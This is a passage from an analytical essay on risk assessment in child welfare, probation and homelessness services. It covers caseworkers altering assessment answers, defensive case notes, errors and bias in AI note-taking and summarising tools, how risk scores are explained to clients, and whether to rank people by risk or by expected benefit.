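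Staff changed their answers for different reasons. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide care. The form covers only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. This resembles a broken-leg case, since staff knew something decisive that the form could not record. Staff also exaggerated needs to get more money for foster parents, because good foster homes are scarce and repeated moves harm children. Some foster parents demanded the rate they had received for a previous child. When the form pointed to a residential centre with no free places, staff changed the answers to match a group home or foster home that had room, even if it could not meet the child's needs.

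The payment rule made this worse. Caseworkers complete the form again every six months, and if the child has improved, the foster parents get less money. Foster parents who take a child to therapy and help the child settle can therefore be paid less than those who do little.

Saxena and Guha call the changes "repair work", the extra effort people put in to make a faulty system function. A program director at the agency denied that staff were gaming the algorithm and said they "bend it however necessary to make it work for the people", as they do with any policy. This fairly describes what staff did for the child who struggled at the holidays, but it is harder to accept in the case of foster parents who, according to one supervisor, were mainly interested in the money.

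Even well-meant changes did harm. Some children went to therapy they did not need, which used up resources in an underfunded system, and the data no longer showed children's actual needs. If staff had recorded an override instead, the same child would have been helped and the state could have learned that the 30-day window misses predictable crises. If staff had recorded that the centre was full, the state could have counted how many children needed a place there, but the altered answers made the shortage look like a lack of need.

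The agency also built its own tool, 7ei, to help staff plan care around a child's experience of trauma. Teams score seven areas, such as the child's relationships and what sets off a crisis, and track how the scores change. A falling score leads to a consultation with a clinical supervisor. Staff liked 7ei much better than the CANS, perhaps partly because it doesn't determine payments or placements, so nobody gains by changing an answer. However, it could not help when a court refused to return a child because of the parents' past.

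## Putting risk on record and explaining it to people

Once workers have followed, overridden or adjusted a score, they have to record what they decided and why, and explain it to someone such as a parent, a defendant or a person waiting for a home. Gale and colleagues call the writing "translating up" and the explaining "translating down". Both often start from the same conversation. A caseworker may visit a mother to persuade her to accept help, and days later may have to use the same visit to give a judge reasons for keeping her child in care.

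### Notes for a later reader

Saxena and colleagues analysed case notes from a Midwestern agency where a family preservation team helps parents get their children back and records its dealings with each family. Colleagues use the notes to follow the case, and the agency uses them to hold staff to account. If the team recommends sending a child home, the notes also go to the district attorney's office. A remark about how a father played with his daughter on a supervised visit can therefore count for or against him in court.

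A caseworker records part of a visit in a note, then reduces the note to a rating on a form, so information is lost at each step. As with the Washington ratings, people who see only the form can't tell what the worker left out.

Workers also know that if a child dies or someone on probation commits a serious offence, reviewers will go through the record to find out what staff knew and what they did about it. Workers can make sure the file shows some action after each sign of danger, even though they cannot guarantee that a family is safe.

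Several notes in the study seem to follow this logic. In one, a school had told a mother that her son had kicked and punched his teacher and an assistant. The boy had said he aimed for people's heads because he knew the head keeps a person alive. The caseworker asked the mother to make sure he wasn't watching violent videos or playing violent games at night, and only much later acknowledged that the boy needed a psychological evaluation. Saxena and colleagues call this defensive decision-making, in which workers give parents something to do mainly to document a response to the risk.

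A reviewer reading that note would find a warning sign followed by an action, although the action was unlikely to help. But the researchers inferred the defensive motive, and a caseworker who believed that violent games were the problem could have written the same note. The English chief inspector who imagined being asked "Why didn't you do it?" is better evidence of defensive motives, because he described his own.

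Another example is less convincing. A case manager did not want to supervise joint visits by two parents with a history of domestic violence, and pointed out that the father had not completed an assessment. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the case manager put personal comfort before the visits, but the case manager also cited the father's mental health and the past violence, which are good reasons for caution. The example does show how much depends on who writes things down, because the episode came to light only through a record made by a colleague on the family preservation team. The researchers suspect that similar decisions elsewhere were never recorded.

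### What 12,391 case notes show

The notes cover 462 families whom the agency began working with around May 2019, and none is later than 2021. After reading several kinds of record, Saxena and colleagues chose the family preservation team's notes because this team met families regularly, while investigators' notes mostly recorded first impressions.

They analysed the notes with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, which researchers then read and name. Ordinary topic models tend to pick out only the dominant themes, so they used CorEx, which lets researchers steer the model with "anchor words". After reading the notes of 30 families, they chose anchors for four kinds of factor: risks within the family ("drug", "anger"), protective factors ("support", "receptive"), systemic factors such as housing and work ("rent", "job"), and procedural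 factors, meaning the laws, court orders and agency rules that everyone has to follow ("court", "voicemail").

The most prominent of the model's 19 topics was substance misuse and mental health, but eight concerned procedures, such as finding services, arranging visits and chasing people who had not called back. Risk scores do not measure any of this work, although it affects whether parents get their children back.

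Under the federal Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997, a state must move to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. Parents have to complete court-ordered classes, treatment and visits in that time, but services often have waiting lists. One mother was still waiting to hear from both a domestic violence service and a therapist. Other parents said the appointments were hard to fit around a full-time job. One couple admitted missing visits with their son because they were looking for a stable home, which they were sure the judge would also want. The caseworker asked for documents to prove it. In a short report to the court, such delays and missed visits could look like a lack of commitment.

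Asking for help can also add to a family's recorded risk. A mother told her caseworker that her home had rodents and that the landlord was slow to act. The caseworker helped by ringing the landlord, but then carried out a home safety assessment that put the infestation permanently on the family's file.

To see how risk changes, the researchers put the notes on each family with 40 or more contacts in order and divided them into ten equal parts. Discussion of risks, hardship and procedures rose and fell together over the life of a case. Lack of money and housing persisted, while violence at home and medical problems came and went, and caseworkers and parents could often deal with them. Even when a case closed, it was often unclear whether the family would be all right.

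These trends measure how much caseworkers wrote about a subject, not how much danger there was. Saxena and colleagues point out that a worker who mentions a need for treatment will naturally mention the waiting list and the court order too, so the topics would rise and fall together anyway. They also chose the four kinds of factor in advance, so it is no surprise that they found all four in the notes. The individual notes are more persuasive, but the study does not show how common such episodes were.

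Saxena and colleagues warn against using notes like these to predict maltreatment, even though they contain information the Colorado model lacked, such as the details of an allegation. Some caseworkers describe a child's mood on every car journey, while others record only the essentials. Inexperienced workers may leave out their own mistakes. A note that a child is being bullied may record a passing problem that a program could count as a lasting risk. Turning notes into numbers also removes the context that made them informative. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, a later study from the same group, tested prediction from case notes and also found limitations.

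They also object that parents have little say in what goes on file. Parents must consent to assessments, but a refusal may count as poor cooperation. When a caseworker asked one mother whether she wanted another psychological evaluation for her son, who was drawing pictures of people getting hurt, she said she was afraid it would only lead to more medication. A note of her answer could make her look protective or obstructive, depending on the wording.

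They also argue that predictive models treat risk as fixed, and that this raises scores and causes needless investigations. The study includes no scores, so it cannot test this. Agencies can also recalculate scores as new records arrive, as the English police force did. The notes do support the view that a score describes a family at one date, and that a worker who reads it months later should check what has changed.

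### When software writes the first draft

Until recently, social workers and probation officers wrote their own notes of meetings they had attended. Many now start from a draft by a language model. In *AI note taking*, from the British Association of Social Workers, one practitioner describes using a tool called Magic Notes. A work phone records the visit, and a draft arrives by email. The practitioner then picks a template, such as a mental capacity assessment, and the software sorts the information under its headings. In the version that Newcastle City Council uses, one program turns speech into text and an OpenAI language model writes the summary, according to the tool's official record.

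These tools have spread quickly. Imogen Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 British local authorities were using one of them in 2025. The government announced in *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* that every probation officer in England and Wales had Justice Transcribe, the probation service's own tool. Staff used it to summarise more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and the end of July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026).

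#### How much time it saves

Councils and charities report large time savings. The children's charity Coram (2025) found in a pilot that staff finished case notes and assessments 50 to 60% faster, and that writing up a supervision meeting took under 10 minutes instead of 40. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot estimated saving about 11 hours a week, nearly a third of a full-time job. Kingston Council cut note-taking for supervision meetings by around 75%, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*.

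Estimates of the time saved by the note-taking tool in probation are uncertain. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75% reduction in note-taking time as an early result of its pilot. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, gives the reported reduction as 50% by June 2026. The ministry has since estimated that the tool saved 200,000 hours, assuming that it saved 10 minutes in each of 1.2 million meetings. It calls this estimate illustrative, and the real saving could be much larger or smaller.

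Saving one worker time can also create work for another. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial by Hertfordshire police of language models for drafting witness statements. Officers spent less time on the statements, but the police disclosure officer and the prosecutors then had to disclose every version to the defence. Something similar could happen in family courts if a parent's lawyer asks for the recording, the transcript and each draft.

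#### Errors and who catches them

The most informative study of these errors comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research organisation where Parker works. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025. Most were enthusiastic, and many felt they could pay more attention to the people they were visiting. But they had also caught serious errors, including gibberish in place of names and false reports that a client was thinking about suicide, which in a parent's file could affect whether a child goes home.

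An accuracy rate is little help in judging this danger. Coram's pilot measured transcript accuracy at over 96%, against a target of 85%. If that figure refers to words, an hour's conversation of 8,000 words would contain up to 320 mistakes. Nearly all would be harmless, but one missing letter turns "he hits me" into "he hit me", which could hide the fact that a child is still in danger.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than inventions. A social worker will notice if a draft says a client is suicidal when the subject never came up. If the draft leaves out a remark about a stairgate, nothing on the page will remind the worker of it. Bias can also escape notice because each summary looks reasonable by itself. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that language models used words such as "disabled" and "complex" much more often for men than for women.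 Similar needs among women were more likely to be left out or described in less serious terms. It is unclear which models most councils use, so the result may not apply to Newcastle's tool, for example.

Social workers take full responsibility for the final text. Some told the institute's researchers that they checked drafts in a few minutes, while others spent hours. The case for these tools depends heavily on how long checking takes. If Justice Transcribe saves 10 minutes a meeting, an officer who spends 10 minutes comparing the summary with the transcript saves no time, unless the ministry's assumption already allows for checking. Staff who check least save the most time. The official progress page *Prisons and probation* lists "no reported incidents" since the national launch in April 2026, but staff can report only the errors they notice.

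Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". The concern extends to criminal cases, as a recent review of the criminal courts recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files. A probation officer writing a sentencing report may then work from a summary of a summary, and the judge would see a third version.

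Still, these tools should fairly be compared with the notes that workers would otherwise have written, often in the evening and from memory. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly might do as well as an overstretched social worker, or better. A full transcript also preserves the client's own words, which case notes seldom do. But there is no test that compares both kinds of record with what happened in the room. Parker says that councils have no detailed information on how the available tools compare for accuracy or bias, and that pressure on resources encourages short pilots.

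Workers also worry about their own part in the record. One social worker, quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, doubted that a transcript would suit a casual style of conversation where the relevant points are "dotted around". Others feared losing their professional judgement and voice. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues question the common assumption that automatic notes leave more room for relationships, because taking notes by hand may be a way of engaging with someone.

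Workers seem to have kept most of the saved time so far, although one team leader told the institute's researchers that managers might later ask for bigger caseloads. Kingston used its savings to improve services that prevent people from needing care. Worcestershire County Council may use an AI tool to help replace more than 20 social care jobs that it is cutting (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*). Such cuts could undermine the safeguard that the tools depend on, because the remaining staff would have less time to check drafts.

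National guidance came after the tools. The Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) with the health department on 20 November. It is the government's foundational guidance for councils in England, and it is not statutory.

#### Drafting the assessment

A language model can also draft the judgement. Tan, Soh and colleagues designed a GPT-4 tool with 27 practitioners in a Southeast Asian country, then tried it with 24 others who brought real, anonymised cases (*Empowering Social Service with AI*, 2025). Practitioners entered rough notes and chose an output, such as a formatted report, a list of risks or a treatment plan.

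Several workers said they could copy and paste the result for routine reports. The tool also seemed to help some of them think through assessments. One said the categories made them think further about the client's problems, and a senior worker found that the analysis broadened their view of a case. Junior workers welcomed suggestions for treatments they had not trained in. Their seniors saw a risk that new workers may not recognise a poor suggestion and may never learn to make the judgement unaided.

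These were short sessions with a model from 2023, so they are better evidence of what practitioners want than of how good today's drafts are. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the seniors' worry would remain, because junior workers will have even less reason to practise writing their own drafts if the model's are nearly always good.

### Asking a language model to read the file

Old records accumulate faster than staff can read them. The probation service in England and Wales has added a search function to its case management system that finds notes similar in meaning to the search terms, even if the wording differs or contains spelling mistakes. The officer still reads the original notes. A software-generated summary saves more time, but the officer then depends on the software to pick out the important information.

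The Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, has gone further. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a government transparency record showing that an AI summary now accompanies every referral, about 1,200 a month. Caseworkers see the summary before the evidence, and nobody has published how often it is right. As with the timing of scores in the Colorado trials, this order may matter. An accurate summary could help caseworkers decide what to look for, while an inaccurate one could send them to the wrong part of the file.

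*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on whether a model can follow a child welfare case. A large Canadian agency was concerned that it kept some families' cases open for longer than necessary, and gave the researchers the files of 720 families, containing 52,748 notes. Most families had a service plan with activities such as "[name] to acquire effective methods for controlling his anger".

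The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small language model that runs on an ordinary computer, so that no confidential data left the premises. They asked it to summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether the note indicated work or progress on the planned activity. One researcher labelled the same 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand, and asked colleagues at the agency about doubtful ones. The table compares the two sets of labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

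| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes the model labelled relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

The model did worst on the longer cases, which the agency most wanted to understand. The published rates imply that about 61 of every 100 notes in the 233–387 day group were relevant to the plan. The model found 52 of these, but also labelled 18 of the other 39 as relevant. A supervisor who relied on it would therefore see progress in 70 notes, about a quarter of which were irrelevant to the plan.

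Some of the errors have technical causes. The model missed a note about a psychiatric admission because it didn't recognise the hospital's initials or the name of a legal form. It treated any mention of safety as relevant to a "safety plan", a specific document in child welfare. The researchers had also removed people's names, so the model could not determine whether the right parent had done what the plan required. A larger current model given the names would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

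A model would still be unable to find the correct label if the agency had not decided what it wanted to count. In one case, the plan said that the agency would help separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents were often at odds, and the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. The agency's staff saw arguments for and against counting this as work on the plan. Managers might not count it, because mediation is not a caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust.

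Plans also go out of date. In the longest cases, the share of notes relevant to the plan fell over time because new problems had replaced the old ones. If a parent is under house arrest, nobody can work on improving visits with the children. A program that reports "no progress" would be right about the plan but could mislead a manager about the caseworker, who may be busy with an emergency. The program might be more useful as a prompt to rewrite the plan than as a measure of anyone's performance.

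### Telling people about risk

In translating down, the worker has to turn a general claim about families or offenders into something one person can understand and act on. Mitchell and Demir (2021) argue that social workers' assumptions about knowledge shape how they share it. Suppose two caseworkers make the same assessment of a mother. One regards the risk as a fact that the assessment has uncovered, so he tells her the result, which she can only accept or dispute. The other regards it as an interpretation of incomplete evidence, so she explains her reasoning and asks what she has missed. The mother is more likely to tell the second caseworker about a grandmother who could help. But she also needs to know where she stands, and a caseworker who presents everything as open to discussion could leave her unprepared for a court hearing.

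Scores are particularly hard to explain. If a parent asks what a 20 means on the Colorado tool, the accurate answer is a 48% chance of foster care within two years. That could easily sound like a threat, because the agency giving the forecast also asks the court to remove children. The answer also doesn't explain what the parent could do differently, because most of the score comes from past records. A useful conversation would cover the present worry, such as a missed drug test, and what the agency would accept as a sign of improvement.

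Sometimes the problem is a language barrier. One of the Midwestern caseworkers told a family not to speak Spanish during a supervised visit, then explained that they could if an interpreter was there, since the caseworker wasn't fluent. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that courts in England and Wales may start to use AI translation, so a probation officer might have to rely on it to talk to a defendant. A translation error could mislead the officer about the offence or the defendant about the sentence.

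#### What people are told about scores

Whether people can see and check their score depends on the kind of tool. The PSA's developers have published its weights, so a defence lawyer with the criminal record can recalculate a client's score. A homeless person could have done the same with the VI-SPDAT, since anyone could download the form. A parent cannot recalculate a predictive model's score without the agency's records and weights. In Allegheny County, families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score, according to the Associated Press investigation mentioned earlier.

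One reason to keep such a score out of court is that it predicts from other families' histories, and a judge might treat a 19 as evidence about this family. But secrecy stops parents from correcting mistakes. A mother who knew that a former partner's record had raised her score could tell the agency that he had moved away. The Associated Press later interviewed a couple with disabilities whose baby the county had placed in foster care. They suspected that the tool had counted their disabilities against them but had no way of finding out.

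The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a limited right to an explanation. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a computer makes alone and that significantly affects them. If a screener or judge looks at a score and then decides, the rule may not apply. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A European agency with a default like Allegheny's might therefore have to explain its scores.

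In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence from a judge who had seen the defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose maker kept secret how it weighted the inputs. The court reasoned that the defendant could check much of the information that went into the score. It also required the reports that judges receive to include written warnings about the tool's limits, but these warnings do not explain to defendants why their scores were high.

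Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to explain the housing tool, which shows that an explanation is possible with some effort. Few agencies offer clients anything similar.

#### Consent to a recording

With AI note-taking, clients at least hear about the tool, because it records them. A Magic Notes leaflet for clients says that the tool transcribes meetings "accurately and unbiasedly" and captures every element of the conversation, which is an overstatement given the errors that social workers found. The leaflet also tells clients they can opt out, but a parent under investigation may not feel free to do so, knowing that a refusal could look like poor cooperation. Some social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers that recording can distress people who have had bad experiences, such as police interviews.

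Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, asked 1,127 carers in England about automated notes, with and without human review. They sorted the answers into four groups: enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant. Views evidently differ even among people who regularly deal with social care. But carers whose relatives need help at home have less to fear from an official record than parents whose children may be removed.

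Parents' objections in the Midwestern files survive only in caseworkers' words. One couple insisted they were not lying, and one caregiver threatened to complain that the caseworker could not handle the family. A recording could show exactly what both sides said. But according to the Magic Notes leaflet, the social worker can access the conversation for only about eight weeks before it is permanently deleted. A parent who first reads the case notes months later, when preparing for court, would have no recording to check them against.

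## Acting to reduce risk while caring for the person

A worker can rate a risk accurately, record it well and explain it clearly without making anyone safer. Someone has to act on the rating, but the agency often does little beyond these steps.

Virginia's Department of Social Services publishes a yearly Safety Score Card on its child protection work. According to All Virginia News' *In-home services cases opened for 31%* (2026), workers rated 25% of the valid referrals on the 2025 card as high or very high risk. The state opened an in-home services case, in which staff support a family while the child stays at home, for 31% of high-risk referrals, up from 23% in 2024. If both figures cover the same group, about 17 of every 100 valid referrals were high-risk but did not lead to an in-home case. The department acknowledged on both years' cards that "only a small portion of high-risk cases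 received in-home services". The cards don't show how many of the other high-risk families got help elsewhere.

A shortage of services may not explain the whole gap, because workers recorded many of these families as needing no more help. In the department's figures for family assessments, a milder alternative to an investigation, workers marked 47% of very-high-risk entries and 53% of high-risk entries as not needing services in the year to June 2025. Some of these families may already have had help, or their rating may have reflected past problems. But workers might also have chosen "not needed" because they had nothing to offer or the parents had refused. Then the records would hide unmet need, as the altered CANS answers did in Wisconsin.

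Virginia has responded partly by holding more family partnership meetings, where relatives and staff plan together. The Virginia Department of Social Services' *Virginia 2026 APSR Measures of Progress* (2026) reports 5,870 of these meetings for high-risk referrals in 2025, up 23% in a year. Case reviewers were satisfied with how the state had handled the needs of children, parents and foster parents in only 36% of cases, against a federal goal of 90%. Just three of the 70 cases that the federal Children's Bureau lists in the review came from in-home services, so the result is weak evidence about those services. Children entered foster care after 8.5% of in-home cases, compared with 9% before. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many children the service kept at home.

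### Risk, need and responsivity

Probation services have a more developed method for turning a rating into a plan, the risk-need-responsivity model, which also underlies the LS/CMI checklist. A man on probation might score high, drink heavily, have no job and read poorly. The risk principle calls for more intensive help and supervision for people at higher risk, so his officer might see him every week instead of every month. Under the need principle, the officer concentrates on changeable factors that contribute to offending, in this case drinking and unemployment.

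The responsivity principle concerns how staff deliver help. Staff should build a good working relationship with the people they help and use cognitive-behavioural methods, which train people to notice and change the thinking that leads them into trouble. They should also adapt the programme to each person, for instance by using spoken exercises instead of worksheets for a man who reads poorly.

A risk tool should reduce reoffending by helping officers follow these principles. *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence* (Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson, 2018) reviewed 73 studies of what happens after professionals use one. Officers mostly followed the risk principle. In one study, police recommended a median of four measures for high-risk perpetrators of domestic violence and two for low-risk ones. But staff may pay more attention to high-risk people even without a tool,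 and only two of the 36 studies on this principle compared practice with and without one.

Officers followed the need principle less well. In seven of 17 studies, plans or services addressed fewer than half of the needs that the assessment had identified, and in nine others the share was only somewhat higher. The one study that found a close match relied on officers' own accounts. Some needs also appear in the plan but never lead to a service. In a study of young offenders, clinicians usually mentioned family or school problems in their reports, but probation officers addressed only 31% of the young people's needs through services. Some of these gaps may be sensible, since nobody can work on many problems at once. In other cases the service doesn't exist or the teenager doesn't turn up.

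The tools have no consistent effect on violence or reoffending, which isn't surprising given these gaps. Two of three randomised trials found fewer aggressive incidents, both on acute psychiatric wards. In one of them, nurses also had a list of things to do when a patient scored above 7, such as relaxation exercises or one-to-one observation, and the list may have mattered more than the score. The third trial used a different tool and found no change. Among nine weaker studies, two found a fall in violence or offending, six found no overall change and one had mixed results. Viljoen and colleagues note that nobody expects an assessment to cure depression either.

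Training and office rules can change how officers use a risk score. After standard training on one youth tool, officers' decisions were not significantly linked to risk levels until their offices had policies on using the tool. Officers who took an intensive course in supervision skills spent more time discussing the attitudes behind offending, and their clients reoffended less.

Researchers also disagree about the model itself. *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model* (Fazel, Hurton and colleagues, 2024) covers 26 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The pooled odds ratio for cognitive-behavioural methods was 1.4, so if 40% of people reoffended after other programmes, about 32% would reoffend after cognitive-behavioural ones. The evidence for the risk principle was weaker, and no meta-analysis of it scored more than 2 out of 7 for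 quality. Its pooled odds ratio is 1.6 in the abstract and 1.7 in the results.

Fazel and colleagues concluded that support for the model was inconsistent and that the evidence was mostly poor. McGuire, Seto and colleagues (2025) replied in *Significantly off target* that these conclusions were "not scientifically justified". The programmes seem to help somewhat, but the case for concentrating them on high-risk people is weaker.

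### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Suppose a child protection worker has time for one more visit this week, and two families would benefit from it. Family A has had serious problems for years, and several agencies already contact them regularly. Family B has a new baby and a mother with untreated depression, and nobody is helping them.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of harm to a child without the visit | 40% | 15% |
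| Risk of harm with the visit | 38% | 5% |
| Reduction in risk | 2 points | 10 points |

A risk score puts family A first. But over 100 such choices, a child would come to harm in about 53 families if workers always visited family A (38 A families and 15 B families), and in about 45 if they always visited family B (40 and 5).

Ranking by risk would give the right answer if a visit cut every family's risk by the same proportion. For example, a visit that prevented a quarter of the harm would lower family A's risk by 10 points and family B's by less than 4. So the choice between the two rankings depends largely on whether an intervention reduces risk by about the same proportion for the people in the most trouble as for everyone else.

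The choice also depends on values. Someone might choose family A because the harm there would be worse, or because the people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim to help. With the figures in the table, that choice would require counting harm to a child in family A more than five times as much as harm to a child in family B.

In the notation used earlier, the risk without a visit is E[Y(0) | X]. The benefit of a visit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome if somebody visits. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that agencies should choose openly which of the two to estimate. They find that developers more often estimate neither, and instead train a model on past outcomes without accounting for who got help.

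Benefit is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same family with and without a visit. Small effects also take large trials to detect. Researchers would need about 9,300 families like A in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point reduction at the usual 5% threshold. They would need about 140 families like B in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point reduction.

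Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two rankings using data from five randomised trials of capital grants for very poor families in India, job training, acupuncture for headaches, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, and smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. There was no such trend in the job training trial.

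When Sharma and Wilder predicted benefit from the available information about each person, ranking by benefit clearly beat ranking by risk only in the trial of class sizes. The data were usually too limited to show who would gain most. They then imitated a much better predictor by letting the model use people's actual results, and ranking by benefit did better in all five trials. Where ranking by benefit did better, a policymaker would usually prefer ranking by risk only if they gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk about 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th.

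That simulation shows the most an agency could achieve, since no agency knows the results in advance. None of the trials concerned child protection, probation or homelessness. The study is therefore a stronger argument for collecting better data on who benefits than for replacing risk scores now.

For a time, Cook County, which includes Chicago, used the kind of rule that Sharma and Wilder tested, recommending supervised release for defendants whose PSA scores passed a threshold. Liu and colleagues estimated how much supervision reduced missed court dates. Supervision seemed to help higher-risk people slightly more, but on average it helped white defendants more than Black or Hispanic ones. Ranking by risk would therefore put some people under supervision who gain little from it. But ranking by benefit would mean supervising defendants of different races at different rates on the basis of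 uncertain estimates. Liu and colleagues do not think the data are strong enough to settle the policy.

Workers may ignore predictions of benefit, just as they ignore risk scores. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool suggesting the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely disregarded it.

### Matching homeless people to services

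Staff in homelessness services have to decide which kind of help to offer as well as whom to help. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that 31 algorithms, just over half of those it examined, predicted who would become homeless or suffer related harm without considering what support was available.

In a 2019 study summarised in *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), Kube, Das and Fowler estimated each household's chance of returning to homelessness after each type of service, and looked for the service with the lowest chance. This could show, for instance, that a family would do as well with a few months' rent as with a long stay in transitional housing, which would free the place for someone else. But the new matching also left some households worse off, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025). When the number of places is fixed, giving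 one household a better match can leave another with a worse one.

These estimates depend on what researchers count as help. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* counts only permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing as interventions. It classes everything else, including shelters and street outreach, as "no treatment", which makes up 77% of enrolments in its data. Some people in this group may have had a great deal of support, so the comparison shows what housing adds to the usual services.

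A third way to rank people is by how likely they are to succeed, which is easily mistaken for ranking by how much they would benefit. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) points out that federal guidelines often ask caseworkers to put vulnerable people first, while funders judge the agency by how many households leave homelessness. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of staying housed with help and 85% without it, while another has a 50% chance with help and 10% without. Helping the first person looks better in the agency's results, but help raises the second person's chance of staying housed eight times as much, by 40 percentage points rather than 5.

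Ranking people by how much they would benefit from housing may not help someone like Martin, the man with schizophrenia who avoids officials. A model can estimate his benefit only from the records of similar people, and people who avoid services leave few records.

A large American county places people in priority queues for public housing by their predicted risk of homelessness. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes adding some chance to the choice of queue, so that the county could learn how much housing helps while still favouring people at higher risk. The researchers tested the idea on records of 2,317 people, but they simulated the outcomes and assumed that housing helped everyone equally. The test therefore shows how well the method might measure an average benefit, not who benefits most.

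### When the intervention does harm

In the examples so far, help always does at least a little good. But some interventions do harm, and even the highest-risk person may be better off without them. In the earlier example, suppose the distress and disruption of a visit were as bad as 3 points of extra risk. Visiting family A would then do more harm than good, even if the worker had time for both families.

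Supervision can create failures as well as prevent them. In Cook County, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Liu and colleagues note that closer surveillance can lead to more technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions rather than new crimes. If 20 of 100 people come home after curfew, their breaches go unrecorded when nobody monitors them, but with electronic tags all 20 could have a violation on file. Some may go back to jail, and the violations may count against them in later decisions.

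Risk ratings can also harm the people they label. Critics cited by Viljoen and colleagues argue that tools wrongly rate many people as high risk, which leads to stigma, needless confinement and less effort at rehabilitation. A low rating may lead staff to withdraw help from someone who still needs it. In a 2008 survey of 1,937 psychiatrists, 87% agreed that risk tools give a false sense of security, though this figure doesn't show how often the tools cause harm.

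Another danger in child protection is that an investigation can make a family tell other people less. If something a boy said to his teacher led to a visit, his mother may tell him to keep quiet at school, or stop taking him to the clinic. His recorded risk could then fall even though he was in as much danger as before. The Colorado trial could not show whether investigations drive families away from doctors, because teams investigated about the same share of reports with and without the scores.

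### Care and control

Care is the third component of risk work in Gale and colleagues' account, and many frontline workers have to combine it with control. The Confederation of European Probation's *Effective practices in probation supervision* describes the aim of probation as reducing reoffending and promoting rehabilitation. Staff manage risk and also work on clients' behaviour and living conditions. The two jobs depend on each other because the responsivity principle calls for a strong relationship between officer and client.

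Reducing risk can conflict with caring for the person. Suppose a man on probation admits to his officer that he drank at the weekend, although the court has forbidden it. If the officer reports him, he will probably not admit it next time. If she says nothing, she keeps his trust but may be held responsible if he gets drunk and hurts someone. She can reduce the problem by telling him at their first meeting what she has to report, though he may then tell her less from the start.

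Workers often cope by treating control as a form of help. *Co-production in the epidemiological clinic* (Gale, Sidhu and Brown, 2019) describes health professionals who had to judge whether people with sleep apnoea, which can make them drowsy, were safe to drive. They saw their everyday work as educating patients, and so avoided much of the conflict between assessing risk and caring. The social workers who treated the Prevent duty as safeguarding did something similar. Seeing the work as help can make it bearable, and may be partly accurate. But a patient who thinks the conversation is only about health may say more than he would if he knew the professional's opinion could lead to him losing his licence.

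Other workers leave room for the client to disagree. Danish prenatal staff are supposed to give advice without steering the woman's choice. In practice, they adjusted to what each woman knew and expected, allowed her to resist, and still offered guidance suited to her situation. A Toronto shelter worker similarly recorded "no medical issues" for a client who was plainly unwell and left the question for another day. Allowing this room is easier in a clinic or a shelter than in child protection, where a delay may leave a child in danger.

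Gale, Sidhu and Brown studied health trainers in a deprived part of England. These lay workers help people at high risk of heart disease change their habits. Many trainers had close ties to the communities they served, which strengthened clients' trust. But these ties also meant that hardly anyone questioned whether the risk estimates were valid or the advice effective, although wider social problems caused much of the ill health. Trust can thus help a worker apply a risk score without making the score more accurate. The analysis draws on only three long accounts by trainers. Their clients were also under much less compulsion than parents or people on probation.

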